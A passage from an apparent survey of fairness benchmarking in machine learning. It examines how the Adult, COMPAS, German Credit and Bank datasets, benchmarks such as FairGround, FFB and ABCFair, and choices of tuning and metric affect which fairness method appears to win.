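Ding and colleagues also compared ACSIncome in 2018 with their reconstruction of Adult. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 14.8 percentage points in the newer data, up from 11.5. They conclude that more data and the passage of time do not necessarily reduce such gaps. That warning is reasonable, but the label also means something different in the two datasets. Consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 was a much less exceptional income in the second.

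### Whether a shared dataset makes papers comparable

The main argument for continuing to use Adult is that researchers need to compare new methods with earlier ones. Hort and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the threshold but still advise researchers to use at least Adult and COMPAS for this reason. According to Fabris and colleagues, a familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm.

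Papers that use Adult often use different versions of it. The full dataset has 48,842 rows. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report 47,621 rows and 10 features, while *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* drops incomplete records and keeps 45,222. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists a version with 32,560 rows, apparently only the training set. The size a paper reports may also differ from the number of rows it uses. Li and colleagues give the size as 48,842 but then remove records with missing values, whereas Xiao and colleagues (2025) state that such benchmark datasets need no further cleaning.

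The inputs also vary. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* leaves the protected attribute out of the model, so the model it treats as the original is what other papers call suppression. Papers also differ in their base models, tuning and fairness formulas, so readers can't assume that two papers' Adult results are comparable. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers have to run both themselves, and they can then use any dataset on which the old method works.

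Heavy reuse of Adult can also make methods look better than they are, even when the data is carefully prepared. When hundreds of papers test methods on the same people, some methods will do well by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish and build on those. A method can also suit peculiarities of Adult, such as how few women in it have high incomes, without working better in general.

Adult is still worth including as one test among several. It is small and quick to use, and a large difference from published results can reveal a programming error. Angelozzi and Arcolezi keep Adult and add ACSIncome for Utah, with the income threshold set at the median, $38,000. Using both datasets allows comparison with earlier papers and gives some idea of whether a result depends on Adult's label.

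### What ACSIncome fixes and what it keeps

ACSIncome is newer and far larger than Adult, and its source and selection rules are clear. Its size helps with rare groups, since even a small share of 1.6 million people includes many positives. It also gives interventions plenty of unfairness to reduce. On 2018 data from California, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports that gradient boosting had a demographic parity difference of 35.3 points between the most and least favoured of five racial groups. On Adult, the conventional models that Li and colleagues tested had a difference of 9.8 points by race, though that figure compares only two groups.

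But ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold. Ding and colleagues chose it so that the task could directly replace Adult, although their software lets users set another. In 2018, 36.9% of people nationally and 41.1% in California were above $50,000. The label is now closer to an even split, but only because prices and wages have risen, and it will keep shifting as they change.

Some researchers have changed the threshold or dropped it. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the median income as its default threshold and then tries other values on both ACSIncome and the reconstructed Adult data. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income instead. This removes the arbitrary threshold, but methods built for yes-or-no predictions can't use such data without changes.

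A threshold set at the median still depends on who is in the data. *Smallset Timelines* compared ACSIncome's usual filters with broader ones that kept people who did not work or who reported a loss. In California, 43.8% of women were above a $36,000 threshold with the usual filters, compared with 29.4% with the broader ones. The broader filters also lowered the median to $22,500.

The study then trained a logistic regression model for each of four combinations of filters and thresholds. In California, the demographic parity difference between men and women changed significantly from one combination to another. In Utah, the equal opportunity difference with the $50,000 threshold varied significantly from its value with the other three combinations. In Connecticut, neither measure changed much, so a researcher who worked only with that state's data could conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

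Like Adult, the new tasks cover only people in the United States, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and ACSIncome still requires a model to predict something that no organisation needs to decide. Ding and colleagues offer the data for comparing algorithms and leave the study of real inequality in income or housing to social scientists. ACSIncome is a better statistical test than Adult, but doing well on either does not show how a method would affect people applying for a loan or a job.

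## How the choice and preparation of datasets change which method wins

As with Adult, the details of COMPAS, German Credit and other popular datasets affect the results of fairness experiments. These results can mislead in three ways. The data may not measure what the task is supposed to predict, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Two papers that name the same dataset may have used different records, columns or groups. And the method that does best on one dataset may do badly on another. Testing on more datasets can show that a ranking of methods doesn't carry over, but it can't correct a label that records the wrong thing.

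### What COMPAS records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained risk scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. In 2016 ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed this using different measures. Researchers have tested fairness methods on the data ever since.

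In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined what the columns in COMPAS and similar risk assessment data stand for. The label records a new arrest, though papers often describe it as reoffending. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who behave the same way can have different labels.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group A, 40% of those in group B, and nobody else. The table gives the equalized odds violation of two models, measured first against arrest records and then against actual reoffending.

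| Model | Violation judged by arrests | Violation judged by reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the people who reoffend | 7.5 points | 0 points |
| Flags exactly the people whom police arrest again | 0 points | 20 points |

A researcher who has only the arrest records would prefer the model that predicts arrests, even though it catches 60% of reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. An intervention that closes the gap measured from arrest records could therefore widen the real gap. Nobody can correct COMPAS for this because nobody knows how many crimes went unrecorded in each group. Some researchers have proposed arrests for violent crime as a less biased label, but Bao and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of arrest for these crimes also varies by race.

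Other pretrial datasets record whether a defendant failed to appear in court. Papers often call this flight risk, but people also miss hearings because of work, transport or scheduling problems, which are related to race and class. In both kinds of data, researchers see outcomes only for people a judge released. If judges detain one group more readily, the people from that group who remain in the data are a more selected sample.

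The race column in COMPAS has problems too. Police officers often fill it in themselves, and one study that Bao and colleagues cite found their entries inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. The column also treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity, so it can't identify people who are both Black and Hispanic.

Some papers even treat the wrong prediction as favourable. One of the researchers behind *It's COMPASlicated* had several times reviewed papers that took a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome, because "high risk" is the positive label in the data. With this mistake, a method meant to give people who won't reoffend an equal chance of a low-risk prediction across groups instead equalises the share of re-arrested people flagged as high risk. It does not address false alarms, which could keep someone in jail for no reason.

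ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the two-year file that many researchers use. The file should contain only people ProPublica could follow for at least two years, which excludes anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. ProPublica removed the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the assessment dates. Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It has little effect on the false negative rate or accuracy of the COMPAS scores, and none on their false positive rate, which depends only on people with no new arrest.

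The error matters more for the simple baselines. A constant classifier that predicts no new arrest for anyone is correct for 54.9% of the people in ProPublica's file and 63.8% of those in the corrected one. If a model had an accuracy of 67% on both files, halving its gap by random replacement would lower its accuracy by about 6 points on the first but only 1.6 on the second. Some interventions that beat random replacement on the usual data might therefore not beat it on the corrected data. These figures are rough, because a retrained model's accuracy would probably change as well.

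### Whether COMPAS can still serve for technical comparisons

*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao and colleagues, advises researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic benchmark and explains why they still do. Reviewers may reject a paper that leaves out a standard dataset, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to reviews, so they favour data that anyone can download.

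*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) gives a more principled reason for using COMPAS. It improves on an earlier method whose developers had tested it on COMPAS. It accepts the criticisms of the dataset but reports COMPAS results purely as a technical comparison with the earlier method, and warns that the data has no reliable ground truth. This use is reasonable because the claim concerns only how two algorithms handle the same data. The results don't support a claim that either algorithm would make courts fairer, and the reason is weak for a method with no predecessor to compare against.

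Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations for papers that only need to illustrate a method. In a simulation, researchers know the true labels as well as the recorded ones, so they can check whether closing the gap measured with the recorded labels also closes the gap measured with the true ones. However, they also choose how to generate the data, so they may build in the assumptions their method needs.

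### German Credit and the missing column for sex

German Credit contains 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, of which 700 are good and 300 bad. By design, the sample has a far higher share of bad loans than the lender had, so the 70% accuracy of a classifier that labels every loan good reflects the sampling rather than the lender's actual share of good loans.

Many papers use the German Credit dataset to compare men and women, but it doesn't reliably record sex. One column combines sex with marital status, and the original code table from the UCI Machine Learning Repository wrongly gives men and women separate codes. Ulrike Grömping identified the error in 2019. The repository's page for her corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), shows that single men share a code with women who are not single. Researchers who use the old table to infer sex therefore count single men as women, and an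 intervention that closes the resulting "gender gap" equalises two groups that each contain both men and women.

The mistake is widespread. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 papers using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender from it. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that use sex as the protected attribute on this data. Software can spread the error further. The R package fairml supplies the data with a "Gender" column, which its developers created by dropping the marital status (R Documentation, *german.credit {fairml}*), and people who download that version have no obvious reason to doubt the column.

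Cooper and colleagues left out the people with the shared code, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The remaining men are all married, divorced, separated or widowed, while the remaining women are single, though they may include widows because the code table doesn't specify a code for them. Any difference between the sexes could therefore be due to marital status. Researchers can still use German Credit to compare age groups, because age has its own column, but 1,000 loans give imprecise results.

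### What a dataset's name leaves out

Two papers that use the same dataset aren't comparable if they prepare it differently, even if its labels are accurate. In 2024, Simson and colleagues examined how 142 papers had used 36 tabular datasets. They counted each paper's use of a dataset as a separate experiment, which gave 280 experiments. They read the papers and their appendices and searched for the code, even when a paper didn't mention any.

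The papers often gave too little information to establish what had been done. Of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, the label could not be identified in 41 and the protected attribute could not be identified in 23. The input features could not be identified in 98 and had to be guessed in another 34, so they were clear in only about half. Usable source code existed for 39% of all 280 experiments.

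The name "COMPAS" covers several files. ProPublica published a full version and separate two-year versions for all crimes and for violent crimes, and some papers use files from elsewhere. Simson and colleagues compiled a larger collection of datasets in 2025 but left out three versions of COMPAS that papers had used, because it was unclear how these differed from ProPublica's.

Papers also differ in how they treat the race column. ProPublica's data has six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 COMPAS papers in the 2024 study, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race, and Simson and colleagues found eight different approaches among them.

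| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Removed people from some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all the data unchanged | 1 |

After this step, 53 of the 59 papers had only two groups left, most often Black and white defendants with everyone else removed. Only the paper that kept all the data had separate categories for Asian and Native American defendants.

These choices can change the measured gap even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a model flags the following shares of 1,000 defendants as high risk.

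| Group | Defendants | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 500 | 50% |
| White | 350 | 30% |
| Hispanic | 100 | 20% |
| All others | 50 | 20% |

The demographic parity difference then depends on which groups the researchers compare.

| Comparison | Difference | People left out |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants only | 20 points | 150 |
| Black defendants and everyone else | 23 points | None |
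| White defendants and everyone else | 13 points | None |
| Highest and lowest of the four groups | 30 points | None |

The differences of 13 and 20 points both describe the same model. If one paper reported 13 for its method and another reported 20, a reader might wrongly conclude that the first paper had the better method.

### Model rankings on the Bank data

Simson and colleagues used the Bank marketing data to test whether preparation also changes the ranking of models. The data describes a Portuguese bank's phone calls to sell long-term deposits, and the task is to predict whether a client will open one. Nine papers in the 2024 study used this data, and they prepared it in seven different ways. Some used a version of the file with 45,211 rows, and others used one with 41,188 rows but more columns. The protected attribute was age, occupation or marital status, except in one paper that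 used both age and occupation. Among the papers that used age, there were three different ways of dividing clients into two groups.

Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models on each of the seven versions. Twelve were the default models of AutoGluon, a tool that trains and tunes models automatically, and the thirteenth was logistic regression. None included a fairness intervention. The researchers ranked the models by F1 score and by fairness, using results from 10 random splits, and compared the rankings between versions.

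They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows invented rankings for five methods on data prepared one way, followed by two possible rankings on the same data prepared another way.

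| Method | Rank on first version | Rank on second version if ρ = 0.7 | Rank on second version if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the three best methods on the first version are still the three best on the second, so a developer who picked the first version's winner would get a good method, if not the best one. With a correlation of 0, the winner drops to fourth place and the worst method rises to second, so choosing a method for the second version by the first ranking is no better than picking one at random.

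On the Bank data, the average correlation between differently prepared versions was 0.75 for F1 score but only 0.04 for fairness, and for some pairs it was negative. Choosing a model by performance therefore gave similar results however the researchers prepared the data, but choosing by fairness did not. In one run, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second-least fair under another.

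Simson and colleagues call their fairness measure the equalized odds difference, but their formula includes only the gap in true positive rates, which is the equal opportunity difference. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable. They suggest this is because selection rates use everyone in the test set, whereas true positive rates use only the positives, who are a small minority in the Bank data.

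If that explanation is right, some of the disagreement comes from chance. A noisy measure would give different rankings on different random splits even if the preparation stayed the same. If the rankings from two sets of splits under one preparation had a correlation of only 0.3, for example, a correlation near zero between two preparations would be much less surprising. The reported correlations are all between different preparations, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from chance and how much from preparation. On average, the best and worst models were also 10 points apart on the fairness measure, compared with 20 points on F1 score, and chance can more easily reorder models when the differences between them are small.

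The seven versions also include different protected attributes. There is no strong reason to expect the model that treats age groups most equally to also treat married and unmarried clients most equally, and a careful reader wouldn't confuse the two comparisons. The 0.04 therefore measures how unreliable the name "Bank" is as a guide to fairness results more than it measures the effect of small changes in preparation, such as moving an age limit.

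Simson and colleagues repeated the test with the algorithms from the 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, most of which are fairness interventions, because the first result might have applied only to ordinary models. Rankings by the ratio of the two groups' selection rates were again unstable across dataset versions. A published ranking of interventions on Bank may therefore not hold for another paper's version of the dataset.

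### Rankings across 44 datasets

For their 2025 collection, called FairGround, Simson and colleagues prepared 44 tabular datasets in a standard way. Combining each dataset with its available protected attributes gave 136 scenarios. They tested an original model and seven interventions in every scenario, with five random seeds and splits:

136 scenarios × 8 methods × 5 seeds = 5,440 models

The interventions included learned fair representations, adversarial training and grid search reduction. The original model was a logistic regression, which was also the base model for the preprocessing and postprocessing methods. For each intervention, the researchers subtracted the original model's score from the treated model's score on two performance measures and two fairness measures.

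Many of these changes were no larger than 0.01, or one percentage point. A change that small is good for a performance score, but for a fairness gap it means that the intervention achieved almost nothing, either because it didn't work or because the original model had little unfairness to reduce. A paper that shows an intervention closing a large gap on two datasets may therefore mislead readers about the intervention's usual effect.

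No intervention ranked first in every scenario. Learned fair representations, grid search reduction and adversarial training tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial training often improved fairness but greatly reduced performance. Because the methods can leave gaps of different sizes, a high rank on fairness alone doesn't show that a method makes the best trade-off.

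FairGround is also weak evidence about threshold adjustment. Its text describes the postprocessing method as group-specific thresholds and cites Hardt and colleagues, but a results table labels it "CalibratedEqOdds", which is a different method. One version of that method did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the label is correct, FairGround didn't test the thresholds that did so well in Cruz and Hardt's experiments.

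### What predicts whether an intervention will work

Simson and colleagues then asked which properties of a dataset affect how well each intervention works. They described every scenario by features such as its size, the amount of missing data and the difference in the share of positives between groups. For each intervention, they trained a random forest to predict the intervention's results from these features and measured which features contributed most to the predictions.

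One property, how well the other columns predict the protected attribute, mattered for all seven interventions when the forest predicted the change in the gap between true positive rates. The difference in shares of positives was important for some interventions and negligible for others. Adversarial training depended more on the types of column, such as the proportion of yes-or-no columns.

This property plausibly matters because proxies can preserve a gap after suppression and let training-only methods treat the groups differently. However, the importance scores don't show whether better proxies help or harm a given method. They also don't prove causation, since datasets with good proxies may differ from the others in other ways. A developer can measure predictability with little effort before choosing an intervention, but the study gives no rule for choosing one based on the result.

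FairGround also shows that researchers miss some interventions' wins when they test only the three most popular datasets. Three of the seven interventions never came first on either fairness measure on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but every intervention came first at least once on the gap in true positive rates across all 44 datasets. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a larger collection gives each method more chances to win, including by luck.

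Few researchers can run every method on 44 datasets, so Simson and colleagues also selected smaller collections. Their procedure starts with the scenario whose results correlate least with the others'. It then repeatedly adds the scenario that correlates least, on average, with those already chosen, using each dataset at most once. The smallest general collection has five scenarios, including health insurance coverage by race and heart disease by sex.

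This makes the test demanding, but it may also favour noisy data. A scenario whose results are mostly random will correlate with nothing, so the procedure will tend to select it. This is a real possibility for the heart disease data, which has only 303 patients. Researchers who use the collection should also expect more disagreement between datasets than in a typical sample, because the procedure selected for it.

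### One method on American and European data

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a European alternative to the usual datasets. They wanted tabular data on Europeans that was publicly downloadable, was no more than 25 years old and had an outcome that was clearly good or bad for the person. A search engine covering more than 200 fairness datasets returned 22 of a suitable type, 14 from the United States and three from Europe. Only one met all the criteria. It contains the school results of students at two Portuguese secondary schools, 649 of them in the version used.

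They then applied one in-processing method to Adult, COMPAS and the student data. With this method, the user sets the lowest acceptable ratio between the groups' selection rates, from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (equal rates). Legast and colleagues trained models across this range and averaged the results over 10 splits.

| Data and protected attribute | Without the constraint | As the constraint became stricter |
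|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Already close to fair | Group fairness generally improved |
| COMPAS, sex | Some unfairness | Fairness worsened between 0.1 and 0.7, then improved as accuracy fell sharply |
| Students, sex | Almost no gap in selection or true positive rates | These gaps were never smaller than at the start |
| Students, age 18 or over | A clear gap in selection rates | Even a weak constraint reduced the gap |

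Tests on Adult alone could make this method look reliable, while tests on COMPAS alone could suggest that moderate settings make matters worse. The comparison covers only one method, so it doesn't show whether the best method differs between datasets. With 649 students and 10 splits, each test set has only about 65 students, so small differences between settings on the student data may be due to chance.

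The result on Adult is also odd. Untreated models in other studies selected men and women at very different rates on this dataset, so an untreated model should not be close to fair. Legast and colleagues also found that accuracy fell and the F1 score rose as soon as they applied any constraint. Both findings would make sense if their untreated model gave very few people a favourable prediction. In that case, the model was an unusual baseline, and the improvement on Adult is weak evidence of how the method compares with a typical untreated model.

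The student data is not an ideal replacement either. It shows almost no gap between the sexes for an intervention to reduce. There is a gap by age, but students aged 18 or over are usually older than their classmates because they have failed a year, and past failure is arguably a legitimate reason to predict a lower mark. Legast and colleagues therefore question whether age should count as a protected attribute here.

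### Whether more datasets solve the problem

Testing every method on many more datasets would make a paper less likely to succeed because of a peculiarity of Adult, and FairGround makes such testing much easier. But the number of datasets overstates how much independent evidence they provide. FairGround's 44 datasets come from about 22 sources, three of them artificial. Ten are versions of the American Community Survey tasks, four of Bank and four of German Credit. The survey tasks at least have different prediction targets, but if a method suits the 1,000 loans in German Credit, the same success could be counted four times.

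Nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States, so winning on most of them mainly shows that a method works on American data. Portugal is second with six datasets, all versions of the Bank or student data, and all four German datasets are versions of German Credit. No dataset comes specifically from an African country. Simson and colleagues built a collection with no more than one dataset per country, but it has only 10 datasets, and they acknowledge that it isn't diverse enough.

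Adding datasets also doesn't help people whom the preparation leaves out. Because some of the seven interventions can handle only two groups, the FairGround experiments merged each protected attribute into a majority and a minority. Merging keeps everyone in the data, unlike the filtering that removes Asian and Native American defendants from COMPAS, but it hides differences within the merged group. In the invented example above, an intervention could lower the share of Black defendants flagged as high risk to 27%, the average for everyone else. The two-group gap would be zero, but the model would still flag 30% of white defendants and 20% of Hispanic defendants.

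Researchers have a reason to merge or remove small groups, since a true positive rate based on a handful of people is almost meaningless. Simson and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has no easy solution, but they would prefer that papers report small groups separately, with a measure of uncertainty, rather than ignore them.

None of the 36 datasets in the 2024 study recorded religion, although anti-discrimination law widely protects it. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no paper used that information to define its groups. These gaps exist partly because privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Without new data, researchers can't find out whether the interventions that work best for sex and race also work for disabled people or religious minorities.

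If all papers prepared their data with FairGround's default settings, their results would be easier to compare, and readers would know which columns and groups the researchers had used. But readers would no longer see whether a method's success depends on those settings. FairGround describes its defaults as a transparent starting point and lets users change them, so a researcher can run the same comparison under several preparations and check whether the same method still wins.

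## What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of two fairness methods is fair if only the intervention differs. Both methods should use the same people, columns, labels, groups and random splits, and the same base model, tuning, relaxation level and access to the protected attribute. Any difference in the results beyond chance then comes from the intervention. The data conditions are easy to meet. A team that prepares one file and runs every method on it avoids the reversals in ranking that different versions of the Bank data produced. The other conditions can conflict, because methods differ in how long they take to train, which base models they work with and what information about people they require.

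### Equal settings, equal trials or equal time

It is better to put equal effort into tuning each method than to give every method the same settings, because shared settings favour the methods they happen to suit. For example, Tan and colleagues found that SGD was the better optimizer on CelebA and Adam on Fitz17k. A study that used one optimizer for both datasets would handicap its models on one of them.

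Researchers who compare optimizers have already had to decide how to measure tuning effort. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) counts random-search trials, each with one randomly drawn combination of settings, and treats the range of settings to draw from as part of the method. It compares methods at several budgets because one that is good enough after a few trials may be more useful than one that is slightly better after many. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also uses several budgets, the smallest being a single run.

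The budget can decide the winner. If a share q of a method's settings work well, the chance of finding at least one of them in B trials is

1 − (1 − q)^B

Suppose half of all settings work well for method P. Only 5% work well for method Q, but its best settings slightly outperform P's. After 5 trials, a developer has a 97% chance of finding good settings for P and a 23% chance for Q. After 50 trials, the chance for Q is 92%. A paper based on few trials would therefore recommend P, and one based on many would probably recommend Q. Each recommendation could be right for readers who run a similar number of trials.

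The same number of trials can take much longer for one method than for another. On Cruz and Hardt's income task, a developer could run about 500 trials of plain gradient boosting in the time needed for 50 trials of exponentiated gradient reduction. Giving each method the same number of trials is better for learning what a method can do, while giving each the same amount of time is better for an organisation with a fixed computing budget. A study can report both comparisons if it records the time of every trial. With random search, it can also estimate the result of running fewer trials by repeatedly drawing that many finished trials and taking the best of each draw. This doesn't work if earlier trials guide later ones, as in the search Tan and colleagues used.

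### The same base model or each method's best

Using the same base model for every method isolates the effect of the intervention. But some methods work with only one base model, and others may work much better with one than with another. An organisation choosing a system would rather see the methods compared with each using its best base model.

A study can make two separate comparisons. In the first, it pairs each intervention with every base model the intervention supports and compares each pairing with the original version of that model. In the second, it compares the best pairings for each intervention with one another, including the best original model with adjusted thresholds. If a method allows only one unusual base model, the study can use unprocessing to obtain the missing original version.

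A comparison can give a clear result even when methods have unequal access to the protected attribute. In NH-Fair, every supervised method except RandAugment uses the attribute in training, and one, which trains a separate classifier for each group, also needs it at decision time. RandAugment did best by the no-harm rule with less information than the other methods, so extra information can't explain its success. If it had lost, the reason would have been unclear. Researchers should compare methods within each level of access, and treat a comparison across levels as conclusive only when the method with less information wins.

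The stage at which a method acts also limits who can use it. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) points out that an outside company can't apply a preprocessing method to a model whose training data is private. A dataset's supplier also can't guarantee the fairness of models that other people train on it.

### FFB and a common training procedure

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), presented at ICLR 2024, applies one procedure to methods that act during training. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that accuracies reported in earlier papers differed by up to 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. To remove such differences, they scaled numerical columns and encoded categories the same way throughout, and stopped training once the learning rate fell below a fixed value.

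One study compared an original model with seven in-processing methods on ten tabular and four image datasets. Three of the methods penalise a gap between groups, two penalise statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, and two use adversarial training. The comparison took 45,079 runs and 14,428 hours of GPU time.

Before comparing the methods, Han and colleagues checked whether the original model had a stable gap to reduce. They trained it 10 times on each dataset with different splits and seeds. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

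| Data and protected attribute | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
| Bank, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |

They recommend Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome for fairness tests and advise against German Credit, Bank and ACSEmployment. German Credit and Bank have large gaps that vary too much between runs, while ACSEmployment has almost no gap by these two measures. Even ACSIncome suits only some tests, because men and women differ clearly in selection rates but hardly in true positive rates.

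Han and colleagues then varied the strength of each method and plotted performance against fairness. HSIC, one of the two methods that penalise dependence, gave the best overall trade-off, although it did less well on images. One of the adversarial methods gave scattered results, and changing its strength had no consistent effect on the gap. To combine datasets in one plot, they divided each method's performance and gap by those of the original model. That ratio is unreliable when the original gap is close to zero. On ACSEmployment, a rise in the gap from 0.6 to 1.2 points would count as doubling the unfairness.

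Tan and colleagues object that FFB covers mainly methods from before 2021 and doesn't tune them systematically, so some of its models may perform worse than they could. HSIC's success against older methods is limited evidence of how it compares with current ones, but the comparison among the older methods can still be sound. The lack of tuning is more serious, because a common training procedure may suit HSIC better than the other methods. FFB also includes no postprocessing, so it can't show whether HSIC does better than group thresholds.

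### ABCFair and matching the problem

ABCFair addresses the possibility that two methods solve different problems. Defrance and colleagues compare methods by the stage at which they intervene, how the data defines groups, which fairness notion they target, and whether they output decisions or scores. They tested four preprocessing methods, five in-processing methods and the group thresholds of Cruz and Hardt, all with a neural network as the base model. The tests covered seven fairness notions, the five American Community Survey tasks and a small school dataset, with five seeds and splits.

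They measure unfairness relative to the overall rate:

violation = largest value, over all groups, of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|

The hypothetical company selects 27% of group A, 7% of group B and 19% of everyone, so its demographic parity violation is |7/19 − 1| = 0.63. If it selected half as many people from each group, the ordinary demographic parity difference would fall from 20 points to 10, but the violation would still be 0.63.

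How the groups are defined can change the result far more than most interventions do. On ACSPublicCoverage, the original model's scores had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 with two groups. The violation was 0.17 when Defrance and colleagues considered several attributes, such as sex and race, one at a time, and 0.48 when they considered combinations of them. A combined group can differ from the average by more than any of the broader groups that contain it.

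The type of output changed which method looked best. The table shows results on the same task for each attribute separately. AUC measures how well the scores rank people. The violation limits are 0.16 for scores and 0.30 for decisions.

| Method | AUC of scores | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no limit | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Fairret KL, a training penalty | 81.2% | No version met the limit |
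| Group thresholds | About 68% | 78.3% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 71.1% | 72.3% |

Group thresholds had a low AUC, probably because they produce only yes-or-no decisions. The AUC of a yes-or-no output is the average of its true positive rate and true negative rate, so replacing scores with decisions usually lowers the AUC even if the thresholds stay the same. The AUC was low even at limits so loose that the original model met them, which fits this explanation. The low AUC matters to an organisation whose staff want to see a score, but it doesn't show that group thresholds make poor decisions.

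The accuracy of exponentiated gradient reduction is harder to explain. It reached only 72.3% even at the loosest limit, about two points above a constant classifier, yet it was one of the best interventions in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. The tuning may explain the low accuracy, because Defrance and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and training length to suit the original model, then used those settings for every method and varied only the strength of the intervention.

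Tan and colleagues object that ABCFair's fixed settings may misrepresent how well methods perform. This bias favors the original model, the opposite of the bias in papers that tune only their own method. They also object that ABCFair covers only tabular data. That limits where its results apply but doesn't make the comparison less fair, and their own benchmark, NH-Fair, covers only images.

ABCFair's choice of task is another weakness. FFB found a demographic parity difference of only 2.1 points between men and women on a smaller sample of ACSPublicCoverage, and advises against using the task. ABCFair's results for two broad groups on this task are therefore weak evidence of how well a method closes a gap. Its results for finer groups are more useful.

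### Choosing a fairness measure

Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics in the 324 publications with experiments. The average publication uses two, and 45% use only one. The most common are the demographic parity difference, in 136 publications, and the equal opportunity difference, in 91. A ratio of selection rates appears in 60 and equalized odds in 51.

With so many metrics available, researchers can usually find one that favours their method. If developers test an ineffective intervention on ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers this figure, but the problem remains unless the developers choose their main metric before they see any results.

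That choice should depend on the harm. If the main harm is that suitable applicants miss interviews, equal opportunity measures it directly. If the worry is that people from one group receive favourable predictions that turn out to be wrong, the relevant measure is precision, which here is the share of invited applicants who are suitable. A fair test must also account for which measures each method can target. Most of the methods in ABCFair can target equal selection rates, while fewer can target equal true positive rates. Methods that can't target a measure needn't be excluded, since some improve it anyway, but a paper should say which methods had the advantage of targeting the measure it reports.

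### An accounting identity between measures

Reporting one measure can hide a loss on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* proves an equation that links several common measures. It builds on earlier proofs that, if groups have different shares of positives, no imperfect model can satisfy all of these measures at once. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the equation is

w₁ × ΔPPV + w₀ × ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR) × (v₁ × ΔTPR + v₀ × ΔFPR) = MSE × [P(S = A | Y = 1) − P(S = A | Y = 0)]

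PPV is precision, and FOR is the share of rejected people whose true label is positive. Each Δ is group A's rate minus group B's. A weight is larger when its prediction or label is common and when both groups are well represented in it. For example, w₁ is P(Ŷ = 1) × P(S = A | Ŷ = 1) × P(S = B | Ŷ = 1). MSE is the mean squared error of a score that assigns PPV to everyone the model selects and FOR to everyone it rejects.

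The paper calls the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. It depends on the model's errors and on how differently the two groups are spread between positives and negatives. An intervention that leaves the error unchanged can't change the total, so it can only move unfairness from one term to another. One that raises the error increases the total.

The company's much lower threshold for group B shows how this works. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last three rows are the terms of the equation multiplied by 100.

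| | Original model | Much lower threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | 16.7 | −0.8 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Gap in precision | 2.6 | 22.2 |
| Gap in share of positives among the rejected | 8.3 | 10.0 |
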